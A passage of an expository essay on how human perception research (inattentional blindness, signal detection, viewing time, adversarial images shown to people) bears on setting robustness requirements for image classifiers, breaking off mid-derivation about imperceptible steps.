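In a common type of crash, a driver stops at a junction, looks both ways and pulls out in front of a motorcycle that was in plain view. Researchers call these "looked but failed to see" crashes. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019) cites an investigation of British motorcycle crashes in which more than a quarter of the fatal ones involved another road user moving into the motorcyclist's path. That amounts to about 90 deaths a year in Britain, and the paper estimates about 100,000 worldwide. Some of these drivers may have seen the motorcycle but misjudged the gap, because people tend to think that smaller vehicles are further away and will take longer to arrive.

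Evidence about what a driver saw often comes from the driver. *The illusion of absence* notes that drivers often say the other road user seemed to appear out of nowhere. A driver who may be to blame has an obvious reason to say this, whatever they saw.

Robbins and colleagues avoided the problem of blame by using a simulator, a real car inside a projection dome. Thirty drivers repeatedly drove up to a crossroads. On some trials the screens went white as the drivers reached it, and the drivers had to name the approaching vehicles and point to where each had been. Each scored trial had two approaching vehicles. Drivers left one out in 20 of these trials (7.4 percent), and 14 of the omitted vehicles were motorcycles. Each driver met a motorcycle on three such trials, so drivers failed to report about 16 percent of the motorcycles. Across three experiments, this figure ranged from 13 to 18 percent.

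In the later experiments, drivers pulling out in front of a motorcycle sometimes failed to report it even though they had looked directly at it. How long they had looked made no difference, but they were more likely to leave it out if they had made several head movements between looking at it and taking the memory test. Robbins and colleagues reason that later head movements cannot change what a driver has already seen, so they suggest that these drivers saw the motorcycle and then forgot it. But the same pattern could arise if drivers kept searching because they had not noticed the motorcycle.

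In *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, Rensink (2025) used a simpler task, in which observers tracked moving items while another item appeared briefly on half of 300 trials. He compared the effects of items that observers said they had seen with the effects of items they said they had not, and concluded that most misses were failures of perception rather than memory. The extra items appeared so often that observers must have come to expect them, yet they still missed some. This suggests that people doing a demanding task can miss an object even when they have been warned about it. Forgetting may play a larger part at a junction, where several seconds can pass between looking and reporting.

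By the strict definition, failing to notice a motorcycle at a junction isn't inattentional blindness, because drivers know that one may come. Swan and colleagues proposed change blindness as another possible cause of some junction crashes involving motorcycles. When human vision is the reference for a machine, the cause matters less than whether the driver could have identified the motorcycle if asked at the right moment.

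### Asking people who noticed nothing

Most of these miss rates count anyone who says "no" as not having seen the object. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested that assumption in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), which reports five online experiments with about 25,000 people. They needed a large sample because each person can be surprised by an unexpected object only once.

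The first experiment used a standard task that Mack and Rock, who coined the term inattentional blindness, developed in the 1990s. A cross appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants judged which of its two arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the left or right edge of the display. Nartker and colleagues then asked the usual question, whether participants had noticed anything unusual that had not been there before, and 107 of the 374 said no. The researchers told these 107 people that there had been a red line and asked them to choose which side it was on, guessing if necessary. Sixty-eight of them (63.6 percent) chose correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

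In three of the experiments, some participants were shown no unexpected object but answered the same questions. Their answers give the false-alarm rate needed to calculate the criterion, which is positive when people tend to say "no".

| Unexpected object | Said they noticed nothing | Sensitivity (d′) of those people | Criterion (c) of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line, 0.2 seconds | 28.6% | Side 0.51 | Not measured |
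| Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 27.7% | Colour 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Red line, 0.2 seconds, with confidence ratings | 30.9% | Side 0.34 (most confident people only) | Not measured |
| Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57.3% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29.0% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 | 0.45 |

All the sensitivities in the table are reliably above zero except the last two values for side. In the fourth and fifth experiments, participants counted how often squares bounced off the edges of a box while the unexpected shape crossed the display. Five seconds is plenty of time to be sure of having seen something, but participants still tended to say "no".

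The high figure for colour in the fourth experiment is probably inflated. Participants tracked either black or white squares, and they missed 29 percent of the unexpected shapes in the colour they were tracking but 87 percent of those in the other colour, so someone who had noticed nothing could work out that the shape was probably in the other colour. Nartker and colleagues therefore switched to orange and green, and the figure fell to a d′ of 0.12, which means about 52 correct answers in 100 for a person with no preference between the two answers. People who say "no" retain some information, but sometimes very little.

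### Separating sensitivity from caution

The fifth experiment shows how much of a miss rate can come from caution. Of the people who saw an unexpected shape, 71 percent said "yes" (H = 0.71). Of those who saw none, 7.3 percent said "yes" after a small statistical correction (F = 0.073). With z(0.71) = 0.55 and z(0.073) = −1.45,

d′ = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.00  and  c = −½ (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45.

(Without rounding along the way, d′ is 2.01.) If people kept the same sensitivity but had no tendency towards either answer, c would be 0. The two rates would then follow from

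H = Φ(d′/2 − c)  and  F = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. With d′ = 2.01 and c = 0, H is 84 percent and F is 16 percent. The miss rate would fall from 29 to 16 percent, although nobody's eyesight or attention had improved. The price would be twice as many false alarms.

In the fourth experiment, where d′ was 1.33 and c was 0.85, setting c to 0 lowers the calculated miss rate from 57 to 25 percent. Most of the difference between the two experiments' miss rates came from caution, since setting c to 0 in both shrinks the gap from 28 percentage points to 9.

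The calculation treats thousands of people as one observer, because each gave a single answer. It also makes the usual assumption that impressions vary equally whether or not an object is present. Nartker and colleagues checked what would happen if impressions varied 25 percent more or less when an object was present. In the fifth experiment, d′ would be between 1.90 and 2.12, and the criterion would hardly change.

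### The reviewers' objections

*eLife* published the study with its reviewers' comments, and one reviewer argued that the results call for only a modest correction. In the first experiment, 39 people who said they had noticed nothing chose the wrong side. If they were guessing, about 39 others must have guessed correctly, so the other 29 who chose correctly had some information. Counting those 29 as having noticed the line reduces the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6 to 20.9 percent. By the same method, the other experiments overstated the rate by about 1 to 8 percentage points.

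Nartker and colleagues replied that this method sorts people into those who saw the line clearly and those who saw nothing. A person who is right 70 percent of the time might see clearly on 40 percent of trials and guess on the rest, or might have weak evidence on every trial. The researchers favour the second view, which gives no natural threshold for counting someone as having seen the object. An engineer can conclude from either view that some people who say "no" have information that a different question would bring out.

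The reviewer also doubted the result for the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. Eighteen of them were then highly confident about which side the line was on, and 14 of those were right. The reviewer thought these 18 had misunderstood the scale, and suggested that the group's accuracy would fall to chance without the 14. Nartker and colleagues answered that misunderstandings should be as common among people who said they had noticed something, but only 28 of the 2,677 who were highly confident of this gave the lowest confidence rating when asked about the side. They also argued that the two answers are compatible, because someone can be sure that nothing was there and also sure that, if anything was, it was on the left.

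Removing only the people who answered correctly would lower any group's score. The published d′ of 0.34 corresponds to about 60 percent correct. Dropping all 18 people would leave about 57 percent, close to the lowest score distinguishable from guessing in a group of this size. The finding for the most confident people is therefore fragile, but the findings for the larger groups do not depend on it.

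The study also lacked a control in which people looked for the unexpected object with no other task, which would show whether the object is easy to see when people attend to it. Nartker and colleagues considered this unnecessary for their question, since the tasks were standard and an orange or green shape stayed on the screen for 5 seconds, but they agreed that future studies could benefit from it. An engineer would need the control because, without it, a miss could mean that the object was too faint or crowded to identify. A brief line near the edge of a display may well be harder to see than a bright moving shape.

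A second reviewer objected that many earlier researchers had asked more than one question. In the experiment on fading colour, for example, Cohen and colleagues followed a general question with three more specific ones. Nartker and colleagues replied that most such follow-up questions still call for a yes-or-no answer, and that people may be reluctant to take back their earlier answer.

The same reviewer asked whether the correct guesses might reflect unconscious processing. Nartker and colleagues think some awareness is more likely, but after the first round of reviews they made this a tentative, secondary claim. Human vision can serve as a reference in either case, because the reference concerns what information a person can use to choose a label.

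Later work has found traces of missed objects even when people are looking for them. In *I'll ask you again* (Ernst and Wolfe, 2026), participants searched pictures for known targets, and whenever they missed one, the next display contained it again in a new place. They found 62 percent of these repeated targets when searching for any member of a category, compared with 85 percent normally, and 80 percent when searching for a specific picture, compared with 94 percent normally. When they did find a repeated target, their eyes reached it sooner than usual, which suggests that they had partly processed it the first time. But the low success rates show that repeating a trial does not necessarily correct a miss.

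### What a "no" means for a requirement

Someone who answers "no" when asked afterwards whether they saw an object may not have seen it, may have seen it and forgotten it, or may not have thought it worth reporting. Rensink (2000), in *When Good Observers Go Bad*, adds that a viewer might see the gorilla as a patch of colours and lines without recognising what it is, and so find nothing unusual to report. A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish these cases. In some of them, the person would have labelled the object correctly if asked about it immediately.

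An engineer who sets a tolerance from people's reports of what they noticed builds their reporting habits into the specification. For example, the engineer might want to know how faint a pedestrian can be before a classifier may ignore it. People watch traffic videos while counting lorries, then say whether they noticed anything unusual. The engineer sets the limit at the pedestrian contrast at which half of them say "yes".

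With a false-alarm rate of 7.3 percent, as in the fifth experiment, people's cut-off for saying "yes" is 1.45 standard deviations above the average impression when no pedestrian is present. Half the people will report the pedestrian when d′ reaches 1.45. If they raised false alarms 16 percent of the time, both the cut-off and the d′ at which half report the pedestrian would be about 1.0. If d′ rises in proportion to contrast, the more cautious group produces a contrast limit 45 percent higher. The classifier may then ignore pedestrians between the two limits only because people were reluctant to say "yes".

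Hu and colleagues avoid most of this problem because their participants were looking for a car in every picture. But if frost made people more cautious about answering "car", their accuracy could fall even if they could still distinguish cars from other things as well as before. With a d′ of 3 and equal numbers of pictures with and without cars, raising c from 0 to 0.5 lowers accuracy from 93 to 91 percent. Here the error would make the estimated human-tolerated range too narrow.

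### AI models that count ribs

Vision-language models also take instructions, so researchers can change the task while keeping the image the same. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) adapted the radiology experiment for four of them: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Shin took 12 chest images from public sources and added either a translucent disc or a yellow star to the left or right lung, which gave 48 test images. Shin then instructed the models either to count the pairs of ribs carefully or to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial.

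Under the counting instruction, the share of replies that mentioned the disc ranged from 0.00 for both OpenAI models to 0.70 for Claude Sonnet. Under the open instruction, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.96. For the star, the share under the counting instruction was again 0.00 for both OpenAI models, and it was 0.50 and 0.54 for the two Claude models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 under the open instruction.

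The image set was small and included two pairs of accidental duplicates and two images that were not X-rays, a labelled drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment. Removing the two non-X-rays or merging the duplicates did not change the direction of any comparison. Two of the language models under test also judged whether each reply mentioned the object, although Shin spot-checked their decisions. On 11 images with no added object, GPT-4o reported something artificial 36 percent of the time under the open instruction, so some of its apparent detections may have been false alarms. After allowing for false alarms, all four models could still distinguish images with an object from those without one.

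Shin found larger omissions in written radiology cases, each of which described a lung nodule and a dangerous second finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The four models mentioned the second finding in nearly all cases when asked for every significant finding, but in only 8 to 53 percent when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. Among stronger models, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding in the few cases where it gave valid replies to both instructions, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83 percent of cases, even when told to report only the nodule.

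Shin argues that following instructions is not a rival explanation, because people also miss the gorilla as a result of being told to count. But the people who counted passes were asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything, whereas the models that counted ribs were not. The rib-counting test therefore does not meet the conditions Hults and colleagues set for measuring inattentional blindness. A model could have detected the disc and left it out because nobody asked. The test would match the human experiment more closely if each model were asked, after counting the ribs, whether the image contained anything else, especially if some images contained no disc.

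## How viewing time, averaging and search alter the measured human range

People can reveal information they did not report before when they are asked a different question or given longer to look. A human-tolerated range therefore depends partly on the experimental procedure. Shen and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, averaged the answers over many viewers and photographs, and chose the strength of each corruption at random. Changing any of these choices could produce a different range from the same people.

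### The argument for a brief look

Shen and colleagues say the time limit makes the comparison between people and machines fairer and limits *recurrent processing*, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Most image classifiers are *feedforward* networks, which pass an image through their layers only once, so a longer viewing time doesn't help them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) make the same case in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, and add that a brief view is thought to make the brain work more like a feedforward network.

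In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu and colleagues (2014) varied the viewing time from 25 milliseconds to 2 seconds and found that people were already fairly accurate at 100 milliseconds.

The time limit matters more when the object is harder to recognise. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues made pictures of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, against a plain background. Twenty-four people chose between two names for each object. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds, and flickering noise followed each picture. Everyone then saw the same pictures without a time limit and took about 2 seconds to answer. Five image classifiers took the same test.

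| | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

For upright objects, people did as well in 150 milliseconds as with unlimited time, so an engineer who tested only those would conclude that the time limit did no harm. For rotated objects, the classifiers roughly matched people who had 150 milliseconds but fell 32 percentage points short of people who had unlimited time.

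Two features of the experiment somewhat exaggerate these differences. In the untimed test, people had already seen the pictures once and could read both names while looking. The researchers had also chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had misidentified them, which put the classifiers at a disadvantage. On the other rotated pictures, the classifiers averaged 80 percent, and people with unlimited time were still almost perfect.

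Ollikka and colleagues also found that brief viewing lowers people's scores without making their errors much more like those of feedforward classifiers. They compared which pictures people and classifiers got wrong, allowing for the overlap expected by chance. The classifiers' errors were more like one another's than like those of people who had seen the pictures for 40 milliseconds. The classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, but people usually got it right. People had more trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline.

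### What people gain from more time

A longer look helps partly because people can move their eyes, which removes most crowding. But Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, found that a longer look also helps with pictures too small to need much eye movement. They showed participants fragments of photographs, each 3 degrees wide, at the point of gaze. The smallest fragments contained so little information that any further reduction would have made them unrecognisable. Participants had to name the object without a list of options.

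| Picture | 200 milliseconds, then a mask | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole object | 99% | 100% |
| Slightly larger fragment | 34% | 93% |
| Smallest recognisable fragment | 18% | 69% |

The mask accounts for part of the difference. Without it, people named 45 percent of the smallest fragments after 200 milliseconds. After 2 seconds they named only about 60 percent, with or without the mask. Benoni and colleagues suggest that the brain needs the extra time to find the parts of the object, such as the tie and jacket in a picture of a man's chest, and check them against what it knows about such objects.

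Ordinary photographs can also take seconds to recognise. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) collected 200,382 answers to 4,771 photographs of household objects for *How hard are computer vision datasets?* They showed each photograph for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a mask, and asked people to choose the object's name from a list of 50. A photograph's *minimum viewing time* is the shortest duration at which at least half the viewers name the object correctly. Some photographs could not be recognised by most people in 250 milliseconds but could be in 10 seconds. These often had poor lighting or partly hidden objects. In a smaller laboratory version, accuracy at 10 seconds was close to 100 percent.

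These times probably underestimate what a street scene would require. Mayo and colleagues cropped each photograph around its object, so viewers did not have to find the object among others, and crowding had little effect. They also found that some online participants' screens showed the 17-millisecond pictures for about twice as long as intended. An extra 17 milliseconds or so would matter much less for a picture shown for 200 milliseconds.

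### Fair comparisons and safe specifications

Researchers may have good reason to limit viewing time when they test whether a classifier's single pass works as well as the first moments of human vision, because a person who studies the picture for 10 seconds is doing a different task. A safety specification, however, states the answers a machine must give, and the correct answer is still "pedestrian" if viewers need two seconds to recognise one.

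A pedestrian standing between parked vans might show only a shoulder and part of a leg, much like the fragments in Benoni and colleagues' experiment. Suppose an engineer treats the loss of the rest of the body as an image change and measures how well people cope with it. If people perform as they did with the slightly larger fragments, their accuracy after 200 milliseconds of viewing will fall from 99 to 34 percent. The engineer will conclude that people cannot tolerate the change, and will not require the classifier to recognise the pedestrian. Without a time limit, accuracy would fall only from 100 to 93 percent, so the picture contains enough information for most people to give the right answer.

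Here the brief view makes the requirement too weak. It can also make the human-tolerated range too wide, as in the earlier example of crowded pedestrians.

A driver often has only a glance, so a manufacturer that wants to claim its system does at least as well as a hurried driver has good reason to measure human performance at a glance. But the vehicle's deadline limits how long the system may take to answer, and a computer can do a different amount of work in 200 milliseconds than a brain can. The engineer can set a time limit for the classifier and still take the correct labels from people who had time to look carefully.

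Careful human vision is also not necessarily too high a standard for a machine. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, scored 97.7 percent on the rotated objects, close to the 98.9 percent that people scored with unlimited time.

### What an average hides

Even with unlimited viewing time, an average can hide serious failures. Shen and colleagues wanted to measure average human performance, and recruited thousands of people partly to reduce the influence of unusual individuals. An average is suitable for comparing typical performance but is much less informative about rare pictures.

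Suppose an experiment collects one answer for each of 1,000 street photographs. The pedestrian is standing in 980 of them and lying in the road after a fall in the other 20. A change in contrast makes the standing figures slightly clearer but makes the fallen ones blend into the tarmac.

| | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Standing pedestrians (980) | 931 | 946 |
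| Fallen pedestrians (20) | 19 | 4 |
| All photographs (1,000) | 950 | 950 |

Accuracy is 95 percent on both versions, so the change falls within the human-tolerated range for accuracy, even though people now miss 16 of the 20 fallen pedestrians instead of 1. Repeating the experiment with more photographs in the same proportions would not reveal these misses, because the average is unchanged. Measuring agreement between the answers to the two versions would work somewhat better, because at least 30 of the 1,000 answers have changed. But if different people label the two versions, their ordinary disagreements could easily hide a difference of 3 percent.

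An average can miss the problem even when nothing offsets it. If the change had no effect on standing pedestrians, overall accuracy would fall from 95 to 93.5 percent. With 125 answers in an interval, the statistical test described earlier would detect that drop only about one time in five.

Standard image collections make this problem more likely because they contain few difficult pictures. Mayo and colleagues found that slightly under 90 percent of the performance measured on ImageNet and ObjectNet comes from images that are easy for people. People took ObjectNet's photographs at home to provide more varied tests, but its mix of easy and hard images was much the same as ImageNet's. The researchers warn that collecting images on which several labellers quickly agree tends to exclude hard ones. A random sample from such a collection will give an average dominated by easy pictures.

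Recognition varied widely between pictures in Benoni and colleagues' results. After 200 milliseconds without a mask, people recognised 45 percent of the smallest fragments on average, but 94 percent recognised the car and only 16 percent recognised the ship, so the average describes neither picture well.

Averages also hide differences between people. If half the viewers report a pedestrian, everyone may be guessing, or half of them may reliably see the pedestrian while the others do not. In the second case, the image contains information that a classifier could use.

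Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, found that such differences can be consistent. They generated ambiguous handwritten digits, such as one that some people read as a 3 and others as a 5, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. They then trained neural networks to predict the answers. A network trained further on one person's answers was about 5 percentage points better at predicting that person than a network trained on the whole group. Predictions improved for 241 of the 246 people. If people had disagreed only because they were guessing, the networks would have had no individual pattern to learn. The team also used pairs of these personalised networks to create digits that two particular people would read differently, and succeeded more often than with a random baseline.

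### Changes that random sampling does not find

An experiment without a short time limit or a misleading average might still give the wrong range, because it tests only some of the possible changes. A test with random noise measures only how people respond to typical noise of a given strength. Someone who wants to change a person's answer can instead search for a particular pattern that does so.

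Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, carried out such a search. They measured each change by its *pixel budget*, the largest Euclidean distance allowed between the original and the altered picture. Their pictures were 224 by 224 pixels with colour values from 0 to 1, so the greatest possible distance between two of them is about 388. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They estimated that random changes of up to 30 leave people's answers stable. A change of 30 spread evenly over the picture would shift each colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, more than the 4 or 8 levels common in tests of classifiers. People may well notice a change of that size, but the usual assumption is that it will not alter the category they report.

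The team looked for exceptions by using a neural network to guide step-by-step changes to photographs, as attackers do to make adversarial examples. The changes were meant to move the network's answer either away from the correct category or towards a chosen one. Some of the networks had ordinary training, and others were robust, meaning that their training had included adversarial examples.

The researchers then showed altered pictures to people recruited online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and participants chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Changes guided by an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. When a robust network guided the changes with a budget of 30, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose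 it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent expected by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same budget, had almost no effect.

Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing is not the main explanation for the effect. The effect also occurred with photographs from outside the original collection. People chose the target category 55 percent of the time for pictures the researchers gathered from the internet and social media.

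Random noise is very unlikely to produce such a pattern, because a picture can change in so many ways. A picture of this size has D = 150,528 colour values. If a random change has total size r, the typical size of its component along any direction chosen in advance is

r/√D.

For a random change of size r = 30, the component along any one direction has a standard deviation of about 0.08. A guided search can put the whole 30 into a direction that affects people's answers. With the most effective network, people began to choose the target category more than 10 percent of the time at a budget of about 9. If this required a component of 9 along one direction, a random change of size 30 would have to be more than 100 standard deviations from the average to produce it. This calculation is simplified, because many patterns may work and their effects need not add up. But it shows why an experimenter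 could test people with millions of random patterns and never find one that has this effect.

The experiment leaves some questions open because participants had to pick one of nine animals even if a picture looked like none of them, and 800 milliseconds is still a short time to study a strange picture. Changes also had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted the networks. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that every photograph can be changed slightly so that people assign it to any chosen category, or that their networks can find all the changes that affect people.

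### Adversarial images shown to people

Earlier studies had found much weaker effects. Elsayed and colleagues used ten ordinary networks, some with an added layer that blurred the edges of the picture as peripheral vision does, to alter photographs by up to 32 levels per colour value. They showed each photograph to participants for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and asked them to choose between two options, such as "cat" and "dog". The 38 participants made more mistakes than with the original photographs, and also more than when the researchers added the same pattern upside down, which should degrade the picture about as much.

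In a second test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog". They chose the intended answer more than half the time, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see. But Elsayed and colleagues report that the changes generally did not alter people's answers when they had unlimited time. For most of those pictures, a classifier should keep its original label.

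Veerabadran and colleagues later found that an effect can remain without a time limit. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they made errors on 13.5 percent of the adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9 percent when the pattern was upside down. The team acknowledges that the pattern may have covered important details. In one of their side-by-side comparisons, with changes of only 2 levels, people chose the intended picture 52 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a neural network not used to create the changes. People also made few errors when naming single altered pictures, even with changes of 16 levels.

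Researchers have also disagreed about whether people and networks interpret adversarial images similarly. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the labels machines would give a wide range of images, including patterns resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

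This criticism is a reason for caution about any experiment with a short list of answers, including the one with nine animals, but it cannot easily explain the main result of Gaziv and colleagues. Participants had the same nine options whether an ordinary or a robust network had guided the changes, but only the changes guided by robust networks had a large effect.

Later work used similar searches to find small changes that make pictures easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust network to strengthen the evidence for the correct answer in pictures of 16 kinds of animal, then asked people to identify the animals. People's accuracy rose with the pixel budget. Standard adjustments to contrast and lighting did not help, although they changed the pictures more. The network's response to an unaltered photograph also helped to predict whether people would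 recognise the animal in it.

Some evidence suggests that image changes within the usual bounds for testing classifiers can also affect people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks that could shift each colour value in a small photograph by at most 8 levels to fool a classifier. Successful attacks "not infrequently" affected human perception in a similar way. This is a reported observation, so it is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. But standard tests count every such case as a mistake by the classifier.

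Recordings from monkeys suggest that the effect begins within the visual system. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to design nearly imperceptible changes to photographs, intended to increase activity at chosen sites in a late visual area. At one site, the original pictures produced between 54 and 294 electrical pulses a second, and the altered ones averaged 514. The method also worked on sequences of cropped pictures, shown for about 180 milliseconds each to imitate natural eye movements. The researchers measured brain activity rather than the monkeys' choices, so the results do not show that the animals saw different objects. Their network predicted that no single pattern would work on every photograph, so a search had to design one for each, which is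 another reason why random noise would miss these patterns.

Even a robust network predicts what people see imperfectly. Reznik and colleagues note that if changes designed with a network also affect people, the network and people must have something in common, but their category boundaries may differ. Their participants had unlimited time, so brief viewing cannot explain the mismatch described earlier. An unsuccessful search with one network doesn't prove that people's answers are stable, because a search with a different network might find a change that the first one missed.

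### When stability under noise is not enough

These results show that people's answers can seem more stable than they are, even when people don't fail to see anything. The people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment responded strongly to the altered pictures. In an experiment with random noise, their answers would have seemed stable only because they were never shown such pictures.

A result from random noise can support a requirement about random noise, but not about every change of the same size. Shen and colleagues similarly separate average performance under realistic corruption from worst-case performance under changes designed to confuse a classifier. If an engineer finds that random changes of up to 30 do not affect people's answers, and then requires a classifier to ignore all changes of up to 30, the classifier would have to keep the label "dog" even for altered pictures that 90 percent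 of people no longer call a dog.

Whether "dog" is still the right answer for those pictures depends on what people say when they have time to look carefully and can answer "none of these". If they see a bird, the right answer has changed, and an attacker could exploit a classifier that obeys the requirement. If they still see a dog, the classifier should keep its label. Neither the size of the change nor the stability of people's answers under random noise is enough to determine the right answer.

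## The errors a classifier is forced into when it copies human misses

If the right answer changes between two images and a classifier gives both the same label, it must be wrong about at least one of them. This makes it possible to count the errors that a requirement forces on a classifier, whatever its design.

### Counting the forced errors

Take a set of image pairs that people treat alike, and let q be the share of pairs whose right answers differ. Suppose a classifier never changes its answer within a pair. Where the right answers differ, its single label can be right for one image at most. A set of n pairs contains 2n images and at least qn errors, so the classifier is wrong about at least

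qn/2n = q/2

of the images. With 10,000 pairs and a q of 4 percent, 400 pairs have different right answers, and the classifier gets at least 400 of the 20,000 images wrong, or 2 percent. More training cannot lower this figure as long as the classifier keeps its answer within every pair.

Real classifiers change some of their answers. Let r be the share of pairs on which the classifier keeps its answer. It changes its answer on the remaining 1 − r, and at best all of those changes fall where the right answers differ. That still leaves a share q − (1 − r) of pairs in which the classifier should have changed its answer and did not. The minimum share of wrong images is therefore

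(q + r − 1)/2

whenever this is positive. If r is 99 percent, the classifier changes 100 answers, which leaves at least 300 errors, or 1.5 percent of the images.

To do that well, the classifier has to change its answer on exactly the right pairs. If its 100 changes fell at random, only about 4 would be among the 400 pairs that need one, leaving 396 errors. The other 96 changes would each add an error, because they would give different labels to two images that have the same correct label. The total would be 492 errors, compared with 400 if the classifier never changed its answer.

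A classifier that labels every image correctly gives the same answer for both images in exactly 96 percent of these pairs, so any rule that requires more agreement excludes it.

The value of q depends on how we define people treating two images alike. If the right answer is the label people give after a careful look, and a pair counts as alike only when those labels match, then q is zero by definition. If a pair counts as alike because people reported no difference across a blank screen, or gave the same label after a fifth of a second, q could be anything from 0 to 1. The experiment that selected the pairs can't determine the value, because it recorded only people's responses.

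The bound also does not determine which kind of error the classifier makes. It misses 400 pedestrians if it answers "road clear" for both photographs in all 400 pairs, and raises 400 false alarms if it answers "pedestrian ahead" for all of them.

### Prediction-preservation and inherited labels

Prediction-preservation demands a high r and never consults the right answer, so the bound applies to it directly. For frost, ResNet50 had to keep 99.2 percent of its answers. If 4 percent of the pairs in the tolerated range were missed relevant changes, any classifier that kept 99.2 percent would be wrong about at least 1.6 percent of the images. A classifier that was always right would fail the requirement. It would keep all its answers for the least altered pairs, assuming that none of those changes mattered, but only 96 percent across the whole range. (The 4 percent is an illustration. To find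 the real share, somebody would have to label the altered images.)

Correctness-preservation is measured against the right answer, so its safety depends on where the labels come from. The formal definition by Hu and colleagues uses the right answer for each altered image, but in practice each altered image is given its original's label. The table shows the effect of this difference on the same 10,000 pairs. Both classifiers are right about every original, so each needs 100 percent accuracy on the altered images to pass.

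| Accuracy on altered images | Classifier that is always right | Classifier that never changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each altered image inherits its original's label | 96% | 100% |
| Somebody labels each altered image afresh | 100% | 96% |

With inherited labels, the perfect classifier fails the requirement and the one that makes 400 errors meets it. Fresh labels reverse the result, provided that the labellers have time to look properly, since a labeller who misses the pedestrian would reintroduce the error.

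Researchers who study attacks on classifiers have long used several definitions of an error on an altered image. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares three of them, for which *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives a compact statement. With O for the right answer, as before, they are:

- prediction change, f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- corrupted instance, f(x′) ≠ O(x)
- error region, f(x′) ≠ O(x′)

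Prediction-preservation counts the first kind of error. Correctness-preservation counts the second kind if altered images keep the original images' labels, and the third if they do not. The 2018 paper notes that the first and third kinds of error coincide when the altered images look the same as the originals to people, human judgement is the ground truth, and the classifier was right about the originals. The 2019 paper adds that the third kind is typically impossible to measure because altered images usually have no labels of their own.

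*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proposes counting a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier gives both images the same label. If the reference labels them differently, any mistake is an ordinary classification error. This rule would exclude relevant changes only when the reference detects them. If the reference is a person who misses a pedestrian present in only one of the images, the change could still count as adversarial.

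### Steps too small to notice

A rule based on unnoticed changes also has a problem when small changes accumulate, as in the video whose colour drifted from yellow to orange.

*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) analysed the same problem in the theory of preferences. Economists generally assumed that indifference is *transitive*, meaning that a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce's counterexample, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, uses 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. Someone who prefers one cube to five will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last.

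Luce replaced transitive indifference with a structure called a *semiorder*, which builds in a just noticeable difference. Scott and Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, this amounts to giving each option x a value u(x) and saying that a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where δ is a fixed threshold. The steps between neighbouring cups are smaller than δ, but 400 of them together are much larger.

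Now replace the cups with 401 photographs, x₀ to x₄₀₀, in which the pedestrian at the kerb gradually fades into the pavement. Nobody notices any single step. If the classifier must keep its answer over every unnoticed step, then

f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(x₄₀₀),

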